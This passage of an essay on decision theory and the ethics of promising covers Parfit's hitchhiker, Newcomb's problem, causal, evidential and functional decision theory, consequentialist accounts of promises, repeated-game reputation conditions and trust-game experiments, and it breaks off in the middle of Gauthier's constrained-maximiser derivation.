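# Why agents who reason about outcomes keep their commitments, and what functional decision theory adds

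## Why a promise can lose its point once the other side has acted

A promise is an assurance that one person gives another about what she will do later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), philosophers care about promises partly because they produce trust and so make cooperation easier. Rachel Cohon, writing on David Hume's theory of promising, adds that most long-term cooperation, including commerce, depends in some way on people's ability to bind themselves now to act later. They need this ability because the two halves of an exchange rarely happen at the same moment. Suppose a builder repairs a roof in March because the owner has promised to pay in April. By April the roof is sound, so the owner no longer needs the promise to get it repaired, and she can choose again whether to pay or keep the money.

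Someone who thinks that promises simply bind her will pay. It is less clear what a consequentialist reasoner will do, meaning someone who chooses by the value of outcomes, whether for herself or for everyone. Thomas Hobbes held that keeping one's word is rational only where one fears punishment for breaking it. Without a power that can compel both sides, he wrote, whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Courts and reputation usually supply a reason to pay, so philosophers use a case without them to find out whether she has any other reason.

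### The traveller in the desert

The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down at midnight in a desert. She stops the only other driver there, a stranger, and offers him a great reward to drive her home. She has no money with her, so she promises to pay when they arrive.

She is transparent, so a blush or her tone of voice gives her away whenever she lies. She is also what Parfit calls "never self-denying", meaning that she never does what she believes will be worse for herself. Once she is home, paying would be worse for her than not paying, so she knows that she would break the promise. The stranger can tell, so he drives on and she spends the night in the desert. Parfit concludes that she would have done better if she had been trustworthy, meaning disposed to keep her promises even when keeping them is worse for her.

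In this debate, a disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. The traveller can lose even if she always picks the best act open to her, because other people respond to her disposition. Parfit contrasts her with a thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and is often wrong. The thief loses because he misjudges his chances, so he could do better by judging them more accurately.

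(Never self-denying is a little different from selfish in the everyday sense. Such a person may love her family and find much of her happiness in theirs. She just never acts against her own interest on balance. "Selfish" is a convenient word for this so long as one remembers the difference.)

Parfit argues that she cannot simply decide, there in the desert, to keep her promise, even though it would benefit her by making the stranger believe her. She knows that paying will be worse for her once she is home, and that she never does what is worse for her. So she knows that she will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If she can decide to pay, she must believe that she will at some point stop being never self-denying, and if that belief is correct, she is no longer the person in the story.

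### Reasoning backwards from the city

Later writers raised the stakes and put numbers on them. In the version that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) made standard, the agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she agrees to visit a cash machine there and give him $1,000. He has no way to enforce the agreement once they arrive, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. For her, dying in the desert would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. The dollar amounts represent how much she values each outcome, so they already include everything she cares about.

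The argument against payment starts at the end of the story and works back.

1. In the city, the ride is over. If she pays, she is $1,000 worse off. If she walks away, she keeps the money, and nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. Suppose too that nobody will hear about it and that she will never need this driver again. If she looks only at what her act will cause, she walks away.
2. In the desert, she can work all this out in advance. When the driver asks whether she will pay, the honest answer is no.
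3. The driver hears her say yes, sees with 99% reliability that she is lying, and leaves.

So an agent who never makes a losing choice among the options in front of her almost certainly dies, because she and the driver can't make a trade they both want. Suppose that the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest passengers, and that death has a value of zero. A person who would pay gets the ride 99% of the time, and survival is worth $999,000 to her after she pays, so her expected value is $989,010. A person who would not pay gets the ride only the 1% of the time that the driver misreads her, and survival is then worth the full $1,000,000, so her expected value is $10,000. Being disposed to pay therefore raises a passenger's expected value by $979,010, even though it costs her $1,000 when she acts on it.

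The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) covers problems of this kind, in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice, taken alone, seems to suit her concerns. The hitchhiker's case is odd even among these because, in the usual version of the story, she never gets to make the bad later choice. She is harmed because the driver predicts that she would make it.

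That makes the driver a predictor, the term for anyone who acts on a forecast of what an agent will do, whether the forecast is certain or only fairly good. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) models him this way. He needs no strange powers or motives. In the wiki entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky describes a selfish driver who does not want the bother of chasing the debt through a small claims court. He also asks follow-up questions, such as whether she has thought through what she will do in the city, so that she can't get by on a sincere feeling of willingness that she works up in the desert and half knows will fade. Her disposition can matter even if he is well short of 99% accurate, as long as her disposition shifts her chance of survival by an amount she values at more than $1,000.

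She would be saved if she could bind herself to pay. A commitment is any declared or settled plan to act in a certain way later, and promises and threats are both commitments. A precommitment is a step taken in advance that forces or strongly ensures the later act. If she could send her bank an irrevocable order from the desert, payable on arrival, she would gladly do so, and the driver would not need to judge from her face whether she would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that agents who die in this dilemma would do better if they could precommit. An ordinary promise leaves her free to refuse once she reaches the city, so the driver has to judge what sort of person she is.

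### The selfish agent and the impartial one

The same trouble can reach an agent who does not favour herself at all. Parfit defines consequentialism, as a moral theory, by the single aim that outcomes be as good as possible, so each person ought to do whatever would make the outcome best. If an agent with that aim reached the city with $1,000, paying the driver would do some good, but giving the money to a charity that treats sick children might do much more. If so, she ought to give it to the charity, and she could have predicted in the desert that she would think so. The driver wants his $1,000 whatever her reasons for not paying, so he leaves her there. She dies, and whatever good she would have done with the rest of her life is lost. By her own standard, that is far worse than $1,000 going to the driver when a charity could have used it better.

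The backward reasoning therefore carries over to the impartial agent, and so does the value of being someone who would pay, but the temptation not to pay changes. A selfish agent who hands over the money simply loses $1,000, whereas an impartial agent counts the driver's gain as much as anyone's. She loses only the difference between the good he would do with the money and the most good she could do with it. If she has no better use for it, she pays and there is no puzzle. The story also needs a driver who is not impartial, since an impartial driver would be very unlikely to let someone die because she wouldn't pay for the ride.

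She may have a further reason to pay that the selfish agent lacks. Parfit stresses that consequentialists can count deception and betrayal, like suffering or inequality, among the things that make outcomes worse. An agent who does so thinks cheating the driver is bad apart from the money he loses. But this reason won't always lead her to pay, because she wants less betrayal in the world, whoever commits it, which differs from the more familiar aim of not betraying anyone oneself. If the $1,000 could prevent two equally serious betrayals elsewhere, she would still keep it from the driver.

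Robert Adams (1989) sets out Parfit's comparison between self-interest and consequentialism. A person who is never self-denying often does worse for herself, whereas consequentialism probably has its bad effects collectively, when everyone tries to bring about the best outcome. Parfit adds that this collective harm may never occur, because so few people are "pure do-gooders". That is a fair point about the harms he has in mind, such as the loss of the strong personal attachments from which most happiness comes. It is less reassuring in the desert case, where the problem can arise with just one known do-gooder and one driver who wants to be paid.

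Critics of consequentialism had an older case about promises. Two people are alone on a desert island, one makes the other a promise, and the other dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers used this case in the mid-twentieth century against act utilitarians, who judge each act by the total happiness it produces. The dead man cannot feel let down, so the usual harm of a broken promise is missing. As in the city, the promise has already had its effect by the time it falls due. The critic objects that the consequentialist's answer in the island case conflicts with ordinary morality, and the consequentialist can reply that ordinary morality is mistaken. She cannot give that reply in the desert case, because the result there is bad by her own standard.

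### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Philosophers usually discuss such cases alongside Newcomb's problem, a more artificial case that Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

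The two standard theories of rational choice give different answers to the problem. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, given what the agent already knows.

An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes. The predictor has already acted, so her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box. If the probability that it is full is *p*, taking it alone has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. An agent who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence about what is in the box. If she takes only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, so she expects $990,000. If she takes both, it is only 1% likely to be full, so she expects $11,000. She therefore takes only the opaque box and usually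 leaves with $1,000,000, while the CDT agent usually leaves with $1,000.

Problems like this are called Newcomblike. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes them as problems in which the agent's act is evidence about the state of the world beyond anything the act causes. EDT takes such evidence into account, but it still doesn't save the hitchhiker. In Newcomb's problem, the agent hasn't yet opened the opaque box, so taking it alone is evidence that it contains the million. The hitchhiker in the city can already see that she has survived, so paying would give her no further evidence of the rescue and would leave her $1,000 poorer. The EDT agent therefore refuses to pay, as the CDT agent does, and so the driver leaves both of them behind.

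The hitchhiker's case is closer to a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box only if he predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 in the first box even after seeing that both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaving the $1,000 is exactly equivalent to paying the driver, and they are puzzled that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suspect that these philosophers are influenced by the moral tone of the desert story, in which refusing to pay means cheating the person who just saved your life. That seems plausible, so the hitchhiker example should be used with care. A reader who feels sure that the agent should pay may be responding to an ordinary duty of honesty or gratitude, which does not settle what an agent who cares only about outcomes has reason to do.

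### What is in dispute

Three questions run together in the hitchhiker case.

With these figures, being trustworthy clearly pays, and a causal decision theorist can agree. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent would gladly bind herself to taking only one box before the predictor makes his prediction, because doing so would cause him to fill it. It is less certain that being trustworthy pays in everyday life. As Parfit remarks, it might be better still to seem trustworthy and break the promises one can break in secret.

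Once in the city, an agent who counts only what the payment will cause does not benefit from keeping the promise to pay, provided no court or reputation is at stake.

Parfit thinks the value of being trustworthy does not make the payment rational. On his view, it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted. Under functional decision theory, their alternative to CDT and EDT, the agent pays because the driver's forecast depends on the same decision procedure as the payment. They accept that paying in the city cannot cause a rescue in the desert, but deny that an agent should consider only what its actions cause.

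## Expectations, reputation and repeated dealings as reasons to keep promises

The hitchhiker's story removes every reason to pay that depends on the effects of paying. Most people who have made a promise have several reasons of this kind to keep it. The other person will suffer if they break it, third parties may hear about it, and the promiser may want something from the same person next year. Anyone who judges acts by their outcomes, including a follower of CDT, can accept all of these reasons.

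### What an expectation is worth

Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, describes how act consequentialists, who judge each act by its results, explain the duty to keep a promise. On their account, a promise raises the other person's expectation that the promisor will do as she said. She ought to keep the promise because, and only to the extent that, meeting that expectation has better results than disappointing it.

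Suppose Ann has promised to drive Ben to the airport. He relies on her and doesn't book a taxi, so he may miss his flight if she doesn't turn up. An impartial agent counts that harm directly, while a selfish one counts it only if she cares about Ben or he can make her regret it.

Some of a promise's value comes before it is kept. Liberman cites the philosopher Jan Narveson on the benefit of looking forward to a promised act and planning around it. Ben has already had that benefit by the time Ann is due, and she can't take it back by staying at home, so it gives her a reason to make the promise but not to keep it. Her reasons to keep it are the missed flight and disappointment Ben would otherwise face, and any effect her absence would have on people's trust later.

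The account fits much of what people ordinarily believe about promises. The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah, who did not hold it himself, pointed out that it explains why a promise binds only if the other person hears and accepts it, and why it binds more strongly the more firmly that person expects it to be kept. It also explains why one should break a promise to avert a disaster, and why promises extracted by fraud or threats don't bind at all, since promising would be less useful without these limits.

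### Too few promises kept, too many made

The oldest objection to this account is that it permits breaking promises too easily. W. D. Ross (1930) imagined a case in which keeping a promise to one person would do him 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would do someone else 1,001. These totals already include the first person's disappointment and any damage to the practice of promising. An act consequentialist must therefore break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought that, according to common-sense morality, only a much larger gain would justify breaking it.

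Consequentialists have answered in different ways. Peter Singer accepts that people should break promises when doing so would clearly do more good, and asks only for a general habit of keeping them. Henry Sidgwick thought it so important that people can rely on each other that, in ordinary cases, hardly any advantage could outweigh the harm of breaking a definite promise. Thomas Carson doubts that anyone can judge the value of outcomes to one part in a thousand, which would make intuitions about Ross's case weak evidence.

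Liberman tries to do better with a concrete case. Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on a plane that has sat on the tarmac for hours. At Brendan's request, Alyssa promises to post a one-star review of the airline. He will never find out whether she posted it, nobody overheard them, one more bad review will make no difference, and Alyssa already breaks casual promises so readily that another breach won't make her less reliable. Writing the review would take her a few irritating minutes. Liberman thinks that Alyssa has at least a weak obligation to write it, and that act consequentialists can't explain why. Liberman also grants that intuitions are unclear when so little is at stake, and that a committed consequentialist won't share hers. Both sides can agree, though, that the expected results give Alyssa no reason to write the review.

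A consequentialist could supply the missing reason by counting kept promises as good in themselves, as Philip Pettit has suggested in passing. Peter Railton objects that consequentialism is meant to explain moral goods in terms of non-moral ones, such as pleasure or friendship, and that the value of keeping a promise is already moral. Another drawback is that, when nobody else will benefit, the promisor has a reason to keep her word only because the theorist has listed kept promises among the good outcomes.

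Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, raises the opposite problem. If the assurance a promise gives is valuable enough to create a duty to keep the promise, it will often be valuable enough to create a duty to make one. In one of his examples, Cecilia is by far the best candidate for mayor, and her only rival is a corrupt demagogue. A utilitarian will tell her to run. If she also promises to run, her supporters will worry less, her rival may spend less on his campaign, and she will be less likely to back out, so on the utilitarian view she has a duty to promise as well. The same reasoning could oblige people to marry, become godparents or enter a business partnership, yet most of us think we are free to make or withhold such promises.

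Liberman thinks that Cholbi overstates the problem. A man may want his partner to marry him because she wishes to, and a proposal made from duty would lack much of the value that was supposed to make it a duty. Liberman accepts that people would still be obliged to make some promises. This implication counts against the expectation account as a description of ordinary morality. It is much less troubling for someone who only wants to know what a promise gives them reason to do, since they may be willing to accept that they should reassure people more often.

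### Hodgson's circle

A different objection is that promises might not create expectations in the first place. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson imagined a society in which everyone is a perfectly rational act-utilitarian and everyone knows it. He argued that nobody there would have any reason to believe a promise.

1. The promisor will do what she promised only if it has the best consequences when the time comes.
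2. Her having promised makes the act more valuable only if the other person now expects it more than he otherwise would.
3. He has good reason to expect it more only if her having promised makes it more valuable in her eyes.
4. She knows this about him, and he knows that she knows it. Her reason to act waits on his expectation, and his expectation waits on her reason to act.

Hodgson calls the greater expectation "a condition precedent for the greater utility", in a passage quoted in Piper's *Utility, Publicity and Manipulation* (1978). Neither can come before the other, so neither arises. Hodgson makes the same argument about telling the truth, so his utilitarians would lose the benefits of communication as well as those of promising. That would be a very bad result by their own standard. It would show that people do better if they don't always live by act-utilitarianism, but *24.231 Ethics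 Handout 15* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009) points out that it wouldn't show the theory is false.

Suppose that driving Ben to the airport would do 8 units of good, and that Ann could do 10 by spending the morning at a food bank. If Ben expects her, he won't have booked a taxi, and leaving him stranded would do 5 units of harm. The food bank is then worth only 5 on balance, so Ann should drive him, as he expected. If Ben doesn't expect her, he will have booked a taxi, so she should go to the food bank, and his expectation is again correct. Both situations are stable, and Ann and Ben can't work out which one they are in just from knowing that they are rational utilitarians. Hodgson is right about that, but his argument also requires that they could never have grounds for believing they are in the one where Ben expects Ann and she drives him.

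Singer replied in 1972 that a speaker usually has a better chance of influencing someone for the good by telling the truth, because a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. The MIT handout answers that this advantage disappears when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether there is a late train on Monday evenings. Singer also suggested that a promise could work as a sincere prediction. The speaker expects to do something because he now believes it will be best, counting the listener's disappointment if he doesn't. The handout grants that this may be possible but doubts that such a prediction would be as useful as a promise, since the listener knows that the speaker will reconsider if something better comes up.

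Singer's most natural reply is that promising is a useful practice that each kept promise helps to support. But one breach does very little harm to a widespread practice, so even a modest gain elsewhere can outweigh this reason for keeping a promise. Piper adds that Singer's examples rely on habits of trust that people already have, whereas Hodgson asked whether act-utilitarians could have such habits.

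David Lewis, also in 1972, objected that Hodgson had tacitly limited his utilitarians to the premises stated in his description of the case, according to the abstract on PhilArchive. In Lewis's example, two utilitarians sit in separate rooms, each with a red and a green button, and good results follow only if both press the same colour. Hodgson's reasoning implies that a message about which button one of them has pressed is useless to the other. Lewis replied that the two may also know that they are truthful whenever it is best to give each other true beliefs. Nothing in the case rules this out, and once they know it, the one who receives the message can act on it.

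Piper thinks this begs the question, because Lewis assumes the very truthfulness whose possibility Hodgson denied. The same complaint applies to Allan Gibbard, who imagined two act-utilitarians who have agreed to play tennis and who know that people in their society have kept such agreements in the past. Piper also objects that both philosophers give the parties only two acts to choose between. Two real utilitarians who have "agreed" to play tennis could each go to the courts, stay at home, walk the dog or do a headstand, and neither has any basis for predicting what the other will do.

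Lewis seems to have the better of this if the question is whether known consequentialists can go on trusting each other's promises. Ben may know that Ann and people like her have turned up in the past, and an act-utilitarian is as free as anyone to learn from experience. Piper's objection has more force if the question is how the practice could start among people who had never had it. But a practice may begin by accident, or among people who weren't utilitarians, and people alive today have inherited one. Liberman likewise thinks that a useful convention breaks the circle. She is more worried that each promisor must still judge whether to follow the convention this time, which is laborious and invites bias in her own favour. (This leads some philosophers to rule consequentialism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their results.)

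So a known consequentialist can make believable promises, but people will expect her to break them when she thinks that is better. Her promise is enough for arranging a lift to the airport, but it is of little use to the driver in the desert, who can foresee that she will think breaking it is better.

### Dealing with the same person again

Gibbard's tennis players have another reason to turn up, since they may want a game next week. Each keeps the agreement partly to teach the other what to expect, which Gibbard called a teaching effect. David Hume had given the selfish version of this reason. Farmers who help each other with the harvest have to take turns, so the one who is helped first could leave the other to manage alone. Promising to return the help gives him a motive to do so, because he risks "never being trusted again in case of failure" (quoted in Liberman).

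How strong this motive is depends on how much the future matters. Take the builder and the roof owner again, and suppose that there is a new repair every year. He works first and she then pays or doesn't. Three letters stand for what one year is worth to her:

- *T*, the temptation, is her payoff if he does the work and she keeps the money.
- *R*, the reward, is her payoff if he does the work and she pays.
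- *P*, the punishment, is her payoff if he refuses to work for her.

*T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*. The discount factor, *δ*, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much next year's payoff counts for her compared with this year's. It may be low because she is impatient or because their dealings may end before then. The builder trusts her until she fails to pay once, and never trusts her after that.

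If she always pays, she gets *R* every year, and the stream is worth

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *δ*).

If she keeps the money this year, she gets *T* now and *P* in every later year, which is worth

*T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*).

Paying is at least as good when *R* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *T* + *δP* / (1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ *T* − *δ*(*T* − *P*), and so

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

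She can't do better by waiting and cheating later, since she faces the same choice every year the builder still trusts her. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

| Discount factor | Value of always paying | Value of keeping the money now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 14.0 |

If she isn't impatient at all, a discount factor of 0.5 means that each year there is an even chance of another deal. She gains 2 by cheating and loses 2 in every later year that they would have traded. She would have less reason to pay if the builder stopped working for her for only one year. She would then lose 2 once, a year from now, and with these numbers she would cheat at any discount factor below 1.

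The same condition holds for an impartial agent if the payoffs measure the good she cares about. *T* − *R* is then the extra good she could do by giving the builder's money to someone else, and *R* − *P* is the good she and the builder do each year by trading.

Reputation extends the argument to people who never deal with each other twice. If a second builder refuses to work for her because he has heard how she treated the first, she loses as much as if the first had refused. The discount factor must also reflect the chance that the news reaches him. Even a small chance of discovery can outweigh a modest gain from breaking a promise when much depends on her reputation.

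This is why the desert story has to include the assumptions that the hitchhiker will never need the driver again and that nobody will hear whether she paid. Suppose instead that she might break down again, and that the same driver would rescue her only if she had paid him the first time. A second rescue would be worth $999,000 to her after she paid for it, so a chance of slightly more than one in a thousand that she would need it would make the first $1,000 worth paying.

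### When both sides know which round is the last

Repetition helps because the owner and the builder always have future dealings to protect. If both know that the builder will retire after ten years, the owner has no future dealings to protect in the tenth year, so she keeps the money. The builder foresees this and refuses to work that year, whatever she has done before. Paying him in the ninth year would therefore earn her nothing in the tenth, so she won't pay then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the builder never starts work, although ten years of honest dealing would have been better for both of them.

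Hodgson applied this kind of reasoning to a dictator called Rex, whom everyone knows to be an act-utilitarian and who wants to deter crime by punishing it. Punishing the last possible offence would deter nobody, so Rex wouldn't do it. Everyone knows that, so punishing the offence before it would deter nobody either, and so on back to the first. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, found that the argument depends on a hidden assumption that nothing Rex does can change what people expect him to do. If seeing one punishment would make people even slightly more inclined to expect another, punishing may have good consequences and so give Rex a reason to punish.

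The builder's case has the same gap. If seeing her pay in the eighth year makes him more willing to trust her in the ninth, she has a reason to pay in the eighth. The unravelling goes all the way back only if he is so sure of how she reasons that he would learn nothing from watching her, and few people are that sure of each other. Regan also thinks it more realistic to suppose that there is no occasion everyone can identify as the last, in which case the condition on the discount factor applies. But if they both know that a job is the last, and she cares only about the money and the roof, repetition gives her no reason to pay for it.

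### Why people keep promises to strangers

Many people keep their word even in the last round, or when there is only one. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg (2006) studied this with a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. The trusted player can take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or choose "Roll", which gives him $10 and gives the first player a five-in-six chance of $12. In some sessions he could send a message beforehand, and many players used it to promise that they would Roll. Messages made players more likely to Roll, and also made them think the other person expected this more. Players who thought the other person expected more of them were more likely to Roll. Charness and Dufwenberg concluded that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about letting down someone who expects them to.

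Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, pointed out that the evidence fits equally well with people liking to keep their word for its own sake. Someone with that preference will Roll after promising to, and will suppose that the other person expects it. To separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the expectation, Vanberg needed people who faced an expectation that someone else's promise had created.

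He recruited 192 students in Jena for eight-round sessions in which no two people met more than once. Pairs of students exchanged short messages, and most promised each other that they would Roll. A computer then chose one of each pair to make the decision, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. In half the pairs, it also gave the decider a new partner from another pair. Only the deciders knew about the switch, so their partners' expectations couldn't depend on it. Deciders could also read the messages their new partner had received from someone else.

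Deciders who had made a promise and still faced the same person chose Roll in 73% of cases (227 of 309). When they faced a new person who had received a promise from someone else, they did so in only 54% (129 of 238), although they thought this person expected it almost as strongly. When the new person had received no promise, the figure was 52%. So in this experiment deciders' own promises made a difference of about 19 percentage points, while another person's promise made hardly any. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping their promises as such.

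Later results are mixed. Experimenters in Rome used the same partner switching with 226 students in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, where only the trusted player sends a message. Players who had promised chose Roll 74% of the time with their original partner and 70% of the time with a new partner who held someone else's promise, a difference that could easily be chance. With a new partner who held no promise, the figure fell to 59%. The partner's expectation seemed to matter, regardless of whose promise had created it. Another experiment, which kept the two-way messages of Vanberg's game and varied the chance of a switch, supported his view instead. Perhaps two people who exchange promises feel that they have an agreement, while someone who makes a promise unprompted mainly wants to avoid disappointing the other person.

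On either explanation, many people have a reason to keep a promise to a stranger they will never meet again. But that reason comes from what they care about, so it belongs in the payoffs. A hitchhiker who would feel more than $1,000 worth of guilt would pay and have no dilemma. The experiments also involve small sums. Keeping the promise cost Vanberg's deciders €4, and about a quarter of those who were still paired with the person they had promised broke their word to save the money.

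### The deathbed and the stranger

Ross (1939) described a promise to which almost none of these reasons apply. A dying man asks a friend to give his property to a certain person after his death, and the friend promises. The intended heir doesn't know about the promise, and somebody else would make better use of the property. As on the desert island, the person who could have felt let down is dead, so he can't spread the news or refuse further dealings. A utilitarian must give the property to the person who would use it better, but Ross thought that honest people don't see it that way.

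Páll Árdal suggested that utilitarians have a reason to keep promises to the dying, because people die more happily if they know that survivors generally keep their word. This reason applies only when others can learn what the survivor did, since breaking a secret promise can't make anyone else's last hours less peaceful.

Alastair Norcross offers a different defence. In his example, John has promised his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple, and on the way a merchant offers to buy it. Norcross suggests that John may do more good over his life because he is firmly disposed to keep promises to his grandfather, and that he might be able to sell the statue only if he were less committed to them. But Norcross accepts that selling it would still be the right act if it had the best consequences. John is then like Parfit's traveller, because a disposition worth having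 leads him to an act that his own standard does not recommend.

In the hitchhiker case, the driver is alive and would be disappointed if he weren't paid, which gives an impartial agent one more reason to pay him. A selfish agent who feels no guilt sees no consequence that favours paying.

One large difference between the two cases is that the driver can tell whether the hitchhiker would keep his promise, while the dying man can't tell whether his friend would. The friend's promise comforts the dying man either way, so a friend who would break it loses nothing by being that sort of person, whereas a hitchhiker who would break his promise does. If the dying man could read faces as well as the driver can, his friend could comfort him only by being someone who would hand over the property.

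## How well others must predict you before trustworthiness pays

Yudkowsky and Soares give their driver an accuracy of 99%, far better than people usually manage by looking at a stranger's face. But even if the driver were much less accurate, the hitchhiker would still do better as someone who pays, so the desert story can bear on ordinary promises too. The accuracy required depends on how much the rescue is worth to her compared with the fare.

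### The hitchhiker's threshold

Let *L* be the value of the rescue to her and *c* the payment, and count death as zero. The driver classifies payers and refusers correctly with the same probability, *a*, and takes only the people he classifies as payers.

A payer gets the ride with probability *a* and then hands over *c*, so her expected value is *a*(*L* − *c*). A refuser gets it only when the driver misreads her, and then keeps her money, so her expected value is (1 − *a*)*L*. Being a payer is better when

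*a*(*L* − *c*) > (1 − *a*)*L*.

Multiplying out gives *aL* − *ac* > *L* − *aL*. Collecting the terms in *a* gives *a*(2*L* − *c*) > *L*, and so

*a* > *L* / (2*L* − *c*).

With the usual figures, the rescue is worth $1,000,000 (*L*) and the fare is $1,000 (*c*), so the threshold is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 0.50025. A driver who was right 5,003 times in 10,000 would be accurate enough. The threshold is this low because the rescue is worth a thousand times the fare.

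If she were in no danger and the lift only saved her a cold night and a missed appointment, it might be worth $2,000 to her. The threshold would then rise to 2,000/3,000, so the driver would have to be right about two times in three.

The same inequality shows how much the rescue must be worth at a given level of driver accuracy. If *a* is above one half, *L* must exceed *ac* / (2*a* − 1). People are about 54% accurate in lie-detection experiments, and at that accuracy *L* must exceed 0.54*c*/0.08, or 6.75*c*. For a fare of $1,000, being a payer is better only if the rescue is worth more than $6,750 to her.

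| Value of the rescue, as a multiple of the payment | Accuracy the driver must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.50025 |

The formula also covers an impartial agent, provided that *L* and *c* measure good as she sees it.

Real judges are rarely equally good at recognizing payers and refusers. If a payer gets the ride with probability *t* and a refuser with probability *f*, being a payer is better when *t*(*L* − *c*) > *fL*, or equivalently when *f*/*t* < 1 − *c*/*L*. For a given *c*/*L*, only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. A wary driver who takes one payer in ten and one refuser in twenty gives payers the same relative advantage as a driver who judges each kind correctly two times in three, because both drivers are twice as likely to take a payer as a refuser.

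These low thresholds assume that the driver acts on his impression, however faint it is. Suppose that half of all stranded travellers are payers, and that the driver cares only about money. If he is right 54% of the time, someone who looks honest to him will pay with probability 0.54, and someone who looks dishonest will pay with probability 0.46. With a fare of $1,000, he expects $540 from a traveller who looks honest and $460 from one who doesn't. He should take both if the trip costs him less than $460 in fuel and time, and neither if it costs more than $540, so his impression changes what he does only between those two figures. Outside that range he treats payers and refusers alike, as would a driver who knew only how many travellers usually pay, and refusers who get a ride come out ahead by the $1,000 fare.

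If the costs to drivers on this road are spread evenly between nothing and $1,000, the next driver has a 50.32% chance of picking up a payer and a 49.68% chance of picking up a refuser. Being a payer is then better only if the rescue is worth more than about 79 times the payment. In the desert story it is worth a thousand times the payment, so the hitchhiker should want to be trustworthy even among drivers who are bad judges and know it. But for most everyday promises, keeping one's word takes away a fair share of the benefit of being trusted, so a weak ability to read faces would not be enough to make trustworthiness worthwhile.

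### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In the desert case only the driver has to judge anyone, but in most agreements each side has to judge the other, since either could cheat. The philosopher David Gauthier modeled this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to show that agents who care only about satisfying their own preferences have reason to be moral.

He uses "straightforward maximiser" for someone who always does whatever has the best expected results for herself. A constrained maximiser does her part in a fair agreement if, given how likely she thinks the others are to do theirs, she expects to do better than she would if nobody cooperated. When she thinks the others will cheat, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

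Two people meet once, and each can cooperate or cheat. Gauthier measures the outcomes for each of them on a scale from 0 to 1:

- 1 is the value of cheating someone who cooperates.
- *u*″ is the value to each if both cooperate.
- *u*′ is the value to each if neither does.
- 0 is the value of cooperating with someone who cheats.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. So 1 > *u*″ > *u*′ > 0. Let *r* be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population.

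Suppose people are transparent, so everyone can see everyone else's disposition. A constrained maximiser cooperates with others of her kind, who are a fraction *r* of the people she meets, and gets *u*″ from them. She gets *u*′ from everyone else, so she averages *ru*″ + (1 − *r*)*u*′. Nobody will cooperate with a straightforward maximiser, so he gets *u*′ every time. She therefore does better by *r*(*u*″ − *u*′), which is positive as long as there is anyone else like her.

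According to Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, an earlier version of the argument had tacitly relied on transparency, and it was Parfit who pointed this out. Gauthier responded by supposing that people are translucent. Others can then judge a person's disposition better than by guessing, but they sometimes get it wrong. The model needs two more symbols to describe their mistakes:

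- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will take him for one of her own kind, while he recognises her, so that he exploits her.

Everyone can count on *u*′, the value of no cooperation, so one can start there and add the gains and losses.

1. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability *r*. With probability *p* they then cooperate, and she gains *u*″ − *u*′.
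2. She meets a straightforward maximiser with probability 1 − *r*. With probability *q* he exploits her, and she loses *u*′.
3. Her expected value is therefore *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′.
4. A straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one with probability *r* and exploits her with probability *q*, which gains him 1 − *u*′. His expected value is *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Constrained maximisation is better when her expected value is higher than his, that is, when

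*rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′ > *rq*(1 − *u*′).

Moving the middle term to the right and dividing everything by *rq*(*u*″ − *u*′) gives Gauthier's condition:

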